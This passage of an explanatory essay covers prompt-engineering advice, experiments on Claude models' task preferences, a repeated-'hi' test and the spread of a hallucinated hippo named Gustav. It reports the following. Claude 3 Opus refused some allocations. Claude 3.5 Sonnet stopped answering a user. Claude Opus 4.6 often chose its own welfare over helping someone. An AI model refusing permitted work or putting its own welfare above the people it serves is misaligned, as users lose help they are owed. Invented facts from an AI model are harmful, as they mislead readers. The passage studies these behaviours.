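It is less clear whether prompts should include examples. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), staff member Thariq Shihipar reported that the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming agent, when used with models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Shihipar wrote that examples of how to use a tool had been confining the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. Willison drew a similar lesson from a July 2026 conversation with the Claude Code team, that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for these models.

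This seems to contradict Witten's advice on examples because the tasks are different. Claude Code's system prompt applies to every request from every user, so an example that suits one job can mislead the model on another. Charlie's prompt did one job repeatedly, and he wanted similar results each time. Witten's worry that Claude would fixate on a lone example was an early version of Shihipar's complaint. Witten's claim that examples matter more than everything else still looks reasonable for matching a style, but it is too strong as a general rule for prompts.

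#### Does prompt engineering still matter?

In July 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, appeared to dismiss prompt engineering. Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic's Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* reports an interview in which he said the skill now was "less about prompt engineering" and more about giving Claude a task that seems slightly too hard, along with a way to check its own work.

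Cherny's main example was a request to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in the programming language Swift. He told Claude to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and not stop until it was done. Cherny presented this as a simple prompt. It is short, but it states the goal, how to check the work, and when to stop. Gordie's eight instructions about answer length did not include all three.

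Cherny also said that there is no "one weird trick". He said people have to work empirically, watching where Claude struggles and then fixing that with better prompting, a reusable set of instructions or the missing context. Witten had taught much the same two years earlier. Cherny's remarks therefore support Witten's view that prompting is explanation plus testing. They do count against collections of tricks, and prefill shows how quickly a trick can stop working.

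Witten and Cherny differ over how much to specify. Cherny thinks experienced programmers often fail by trying to make the model do a job exactly as they would have done it. Witten was willing to spend hours choosing examples, and some of that care is probably wasted on a 2026 model writing code. But Cherny was talking about work that a program can check. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can't show whether a tweet is embarrassing, so someone still has to tell the model what a good tweet looks like.

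Anthropic also still teaches the older skill of writing prompts. In *The prompting playbook*, a 2026 talk at the company's developer event in London, Margot Vanlar worked on a prompt for an agent that had to pass cases to a human when necessary but still give whatever information it could. Vanlar first cleaned up the existing prompt, then used test cases to find specific failures and revised the prompt to fix them.

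## Witten's experiments and posts on Claude's behaviour

In April 2025 Witten published an experiment on whether Claude models have favourite subjects. Witten thought that models, like people, might answer politely rather than truthfully when asked what they want. People are more honest when something depends on the answer, and someone who claims to like a band may still turn down a concert ticket. Witten therefore looked for revealed preferences, which are inferred from what someone chooses, not from what they say they like.

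### Dividing ten calls with GPT-4o

For each topic, a Claude model had ten calls to divide between itself and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each call was a question that a program would send to a model, and the question would be the same in all ten. Witten hoped that a model would keep more of the calls when it liked the topic.

The topics were quantum mechanics, Buddhism, silence, recursive self-awareness (being aware of one's own awareness), bioluminescence and lucid dreaming. Witten's script began with a warm-up, such as a request to explain quantum superposition. It then thanked the model, offered the choice, and asked for a decision in JSON with the reasoning.

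In the prompt, Witten promised that the program would discard the answers to the ten calls. He also included the entire script, so the model could check this promise and see that the calls would really go out. He admitted that he could have been lying about running the script, but thought showing it would help bring out more reliable preferences.

He ran the script 25 times for each combination of model and topic, or 900 times in all. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" in the results is a common nickname for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

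| Model | Usual split | Differences between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Very varied, including all ten calls to GPT-4o and none to either model | Seemed to favour self-awareness |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Five each, almost every time | Hardly any |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Mostly five each | Silence and especially quantum mechanics were exceptions; few valid answers on self-awareness |
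| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Most calls for itself, rarely five each | Always kept the majority on Buddhism and self-awareness |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Like 3.6 Sonnet, with somewhat more even splits | Much like 3.6 Sonnet, except on silence |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mostly five each | Kept more on Buddhism, self-awareness and bioluminescence than on the other three |

A few of the models' reasons fit Witten's idea. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was more curious about its own potential lucid dreaming, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed a slight preference for itself to "digital self-interest". More often, a model that kept most of the calls wrote that it would give better answers. Claude 3.6 Sonnet mentioned special training in Buddhist texts, which it had no obvious way of knowing about.

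Models that split the calls evenly or favoured GPT-4o often wrote that they wanted to avoid bias. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to allocate any calls, writing that generating answers only to discard them wasted resources. Claude 3 Sonnet also refused once or twice.

### What the splits can show

Six models responded in clearly different ways to the same kind of prompt. Twenty-five runs are enough to distinguish between a model that nearly always keeps the majority and one that nearly always splits the calls evenly, but it is much harder to say whether the splits reveal what a model likes.

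Reasons about usefulness are a problem because nobody was going to use the answers. A model that keeps the calls because it expects to do a better job shows confidence, or a habit of sounding helpful, rather than an interest in the topic. Worries about bias cause the opposite problem, since a model that always splits the calls evenly to look fair could be hiding any preference. The stated reasons may not explain the choices either, and Witten himself had told developers to distrust explanations that a model writes after making a decision.

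A better sign of interest is how a model's split changes across topics. A model that gives itself seven calls on every topic favours itself in general, but if it gives itself five on most topics and eight on one, that topic stands out. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on quantum mechanics is stronger evidence of interest than Claude 3.6 Sonnet's general tendency to keep most of the calls.

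Even then, Witten used only one follow-up question per topic, and the questions differed widely in kind. For silence, he asked what colour it might be if it weren't golden. For bioluminescence, he asked about the biochemical pathways in fireflies. For self-awareness, he asked how "you" could use it to improve "your own thought processes", which practically invites a model to answer for itself. A split could reflect the style of the question as easily as the subject. Several questions per topic, some factual and some playful, would have helped to separate the two.

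Refusals also went missing from the data. The script skipped any reply without valid JSON, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly failed to produce JSON on self-awareness, so its histogram for that topic covers a minority of the runs. The missing replies might have shown reluctance or confusion, or just been long essays. The script also recorded a missing number as zero, so a reply with the wrong labels would look the same as a refusal to allocate any calls. The explanations Witten quotes show that at least some of the zeros were genuine refusals.

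#### Problems in the script

The printed script has a mistake that affects the stakes. Its function for calling GPT-4o needs OpenAI's software library, but the script imports that library only inside a different function. In Python, a name imported inside one function isn't available in another, so every GPT-4o call would have failed. The script would have printed an error, carried on, and still counted the failed calls in its final totals.

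This could not have changed the splits directly, because the script collected all the decisions before making any of the calls. But in the version Witten published, a call given to GPT-4o reached no model. A model that traced the code carefully enough could have noticed this, though none of the explanations he quotes mentions it. Witten may also have run a slightly different copy of the script.

The warm-up had no effect either. The script saved the model's first answer but didn't include it in the next request, so the model was thanked for an explanation it couldn't see. The script also listed Claude 3 Opus as the default model, and Witten would have selected another model outside the text that the model could read, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had some reason to think the calls would go to Opus.

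The stakes were also weaker than a concert ticket. Each call would start a new conversation with no memory of the choice, so the model gained nothing in the conversation where it made the decision. The stakes can work only if a model gives weight to what happens in other conversations, which the experiment doesn't test.

### Later tests of model preferences

In 2025, Anthropic ran larger tests on Claude Opus 4 using pairs of tasks. They found a strong preference against harmful tasks and a weak preference for easier tasks over harder ones, but no measurable link between preference and topic, such as science or the arts. This is some evidence against the idea that Claude models have favourite subjects, although Witten did not test Opus 4.

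In its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test with 3,600 tasks. It based 3,170 of them on what people really ask Claude to do. The other 430 included harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose what to explore. The model saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A task gains points when the model chooses it over another, and gains more if the other task is highly rated.

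Mythos Preview tended to choose tasks that were helpful, harmless and difficult. At first it also seemed to have an unusual preference for inventing languages, much like one of the special interests in Witten's experiment. But when Anthropic varied the tasks, the model showed just as strong a preference for inventing musical, mathematical or ecological systems, and a much weaker one for a language task that only involved writing a simple vocabulary list. The preference was apparently for complexity and novelty rather than languages. Witten's experiment had no such check, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on quantum mechanics could have a similar explanation.

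Anthropic also varied the wording of the choice. Rankings under most of the alternative wordings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with one another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But when Anthropic asked which task seemed most helpful, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's ordinary preferences. So for this model at least, choosing a task differs from judging it useful. This result answers one of the doubts about Witten's method in principle, but it can't show what the older models were doing when they wrote about usefulness.

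Larger changes in framing had larger effects. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose between a measure meant to improve its own welfare and a chance to be slightly helpful to someone. It chose the welfare measure 47% of the time when they asked plainly, 80% when they said they were from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% when they added that training might make models undervalue their own welfare.

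#### Saying and choosing

An Eleos AI Research assessment of two earlier versions of Mythos Preview gives some support to Witten's reason for adding stakes. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, the model's stated task preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to state a preference for creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

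That last result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the model chose difficult tasks. The two groups used different tests and different versions of the model, so each could be right about its own set-up. Still, the results show that there are different ways to ask a model to choose, and that they don't always produce the same answer.

Eleos also tested reluctance more neatly, by telling Mythos Preview that the user didn't care whether the work got done. The model then declined many requests for cheerful corporate prose, which it wrote without protest when instructed to, though it still did other mundane tasks. This made it easy for the model to decline, which Witten's fixed total of ten calls did not.

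#### Are the preferences stable?

A later experiment by another researcher used 12 options with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten were tasks that Opus 4 had liked most or least in Anthropic's tests, and the other two were doing nothing and doing anything the model liked. The researcher fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option *i* a rating *r* so that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = e^(*rᵢ*) / (e^(*rᵢ*) + e^(*rⱼ*))

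Doing nothing had a rating of zero, so a positive rating means that the model would more than half the time choose the task over doing nothing.

Both models agreed on which tasks were better than doing nothing, whether they answered freely or in a fixed JSON format. But the size of the ratings varied a lot, and for some tasks the difference between formats was too large to be chance. This was partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when answering freely, while the JSON format forced them to pick. Witten had also asked for JSON, so some of his results may depend on the format.

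The researcher also tested whether preferences add up by offering pairs of consecutive tasks. The rating for a pair roughly followed the sum of the two tasks' separate ratings, as it would if the ratings measured something real. But Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing, and sequences of those same tasks below it. Someone who enjoys one task but not two in a row might respond that way, but so might a model reacting to the form of the question.

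Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026) rejects the idea that models have preferences. It criticises posts claiming that a model prefers React because it chose React when asked, in an empty chat, which web framework to use. In a project full of files written for Svelte, a rival framework, the answer to the same question will probably be Svelte. On this view, an answer given without context mostly reflects what was common in the training data.

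This is a good argument against treating one answer in one setting as a fixed taste. It explains Witten's results less well, because he kept the setting much the same and the six models still behaved differently, so something about the models must account for the difference. Context also affects what people choose, but nobody concludes from this that people have no preferences. Microsoft is right that Witten tested only one setting, a prompt containing a long script, and other settings might have produced different favourites.

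### Sending nothing but "hi"

Witten had previously compared how Claude reacted to an odd situation. The Mythos Preview system card describes an informal test in which a user repeatedly sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet the word "hi". The model became irritated, warned that it would stop responding, then answered "[No response]". Anthropic doesn't name the user, but links to a post from Witten's account. The post's number dates it to just after midnight UTC on 23 August 2024.

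Given the link, this test was probably Witten's, though the description is Anthropic's. The card also describes how other models responded. Claude 3 Opus treated the repetition as a kind of meditation and invited the user to move on when ready. Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number as the count went up, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. The last two models were released after the August 2024 post, so their results must have come from later tests, which the card doesn't credit to anyone.

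Anthropic first studied the behaviour at scale for Mythos Preview. The model was usually confused for about seven messages, then found a way to entertain itself, such as a story or a newsletter, which it built up over 50 to 100 messages. In one conversation, 11 animals from "Hi-topia" went on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Big moments tended to come at round numbers, and the replies eventually shrank to an emoji or a "hi". Many of the stories touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard.

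The blog Coagulopath (2026) was unimpressed, arguing that no ordinary user types "hi" hundreds of times, so the model can tell it is being tested and reasonably guesses that the tester wants something creative. If so, the funny stories are a response to an unwritten request.

That seems a fair reading of Mythos Preview's stories, and a good reason not to take their loneliness as a report of how the model feels. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet got annoyed and stopped answering when given the same hint. As with the ten calls, the differences between models are easier to establish than the reasons for them, and the 3.5 Sonnet result is only one anecdote.

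### Gustav the hippo

In May 2025 Witten told the story of a nonexistent hippo. In June 2023, a colleague at Anthropic had made a slide for a prompting tutorial. It showed how to reduce hallucinations by "giving Claude an out", or letting it say it doesn't know. The example was a question about the heaviest hippo of all time, and the hallucinated answer was Gustav, a 9,000-pound animal at the Munich Zoo. Anthropic shared the slides publicly.

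Witten was due to present the slide that August, so he checked that Gustav wasn't real. He found no record online of Gustav or of any other individual that held the title. Around Thanksgiving, someone wrote to him to suggest changing the example, saying there was a real record-holder. As evidence, they sent a page from the website American Oceans.

Witten looked up the page in the Internet Archive and found that it was new that autumn. The page also contradicted itself by giving the Guinness World Record, lower down, to a hippo named Bertie. He also found a Medium article that reworked Anthropic's slides. Its writer had apparently asked the question again and got a hippo called Humphrey.

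Witten inferred from this that someone had copied the slides into a Medium post, and that someone else had fed the post to a language model, which wrote up the example as fact. For a while after that, Amazon's Alexa cited American Oceans when asked about the heaviest hippo. For a few months, Google gave the hippo's name as "Hubert" and cited Anthropic's prompting documentation, where the company had rerun the example with a newer model and got a different answer.

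Some of these links are much better supported than others:

| Link | Evidence in Witten's account |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's slides to the Medium post | Good: the post reworked the same slides |
| Medium post to American Oceans | Inferred from the subject and the date of the page |
| A language model wrote the American Oceans page | Inferred from the contradiction and other suspicious articles on the site |
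| American Oceans to Alexa | Good: Alexa cited the site |
| Anthropic's documentation to Google's "Hubert" | Good: Google cited the documentation |
| Gustav to Google's unnamed German hippo in 2025 | Inferred because both lived in Germany |

The middle of the chain is the weakest part. Witten doesn't date the Medium post, so we can't tell from his account whether it came before the American Oceans page. He also noticed that real hippos named Humphrey and Bertie had been in the news for other reasons, and that a giant crocodile named Gustav is well known. This helps explain why models produce those names, but it also means a model could have generated a similar hippo for American Oceans without anyone copying the slides.

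AI Engineer credits Witten with tracing Gustav from the prompting example into generated web pages and search results, and draws the lesson that repeated fabrications can look like independent confirmation. The Google case supports this even without the uncertain links. Google's search engine took an example of a false answer from a document about preventing them and presented it as true. Witten advised developers to ask a model to find supporting quotations first, but that wouldn't have helped if the quotation came from one of the generated pages.

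By May 2025, Google's AI Overview no longer named the heaviest hippo, but it still claimed that the animal had lived in Germany. Witten wondered whether writing about Gustav would make the problem worse.

He also tried the question on the new Claude 4 models, telling them not to search the web. In the Claude app, Opus 4 answered correctly all five times, though a model that made up a hippo a third of the time would still do that about 13% of the time. Sonnet 4 made up a hippo in the app but not in the Console, possibly because the app adds Anthropic's system prompt.
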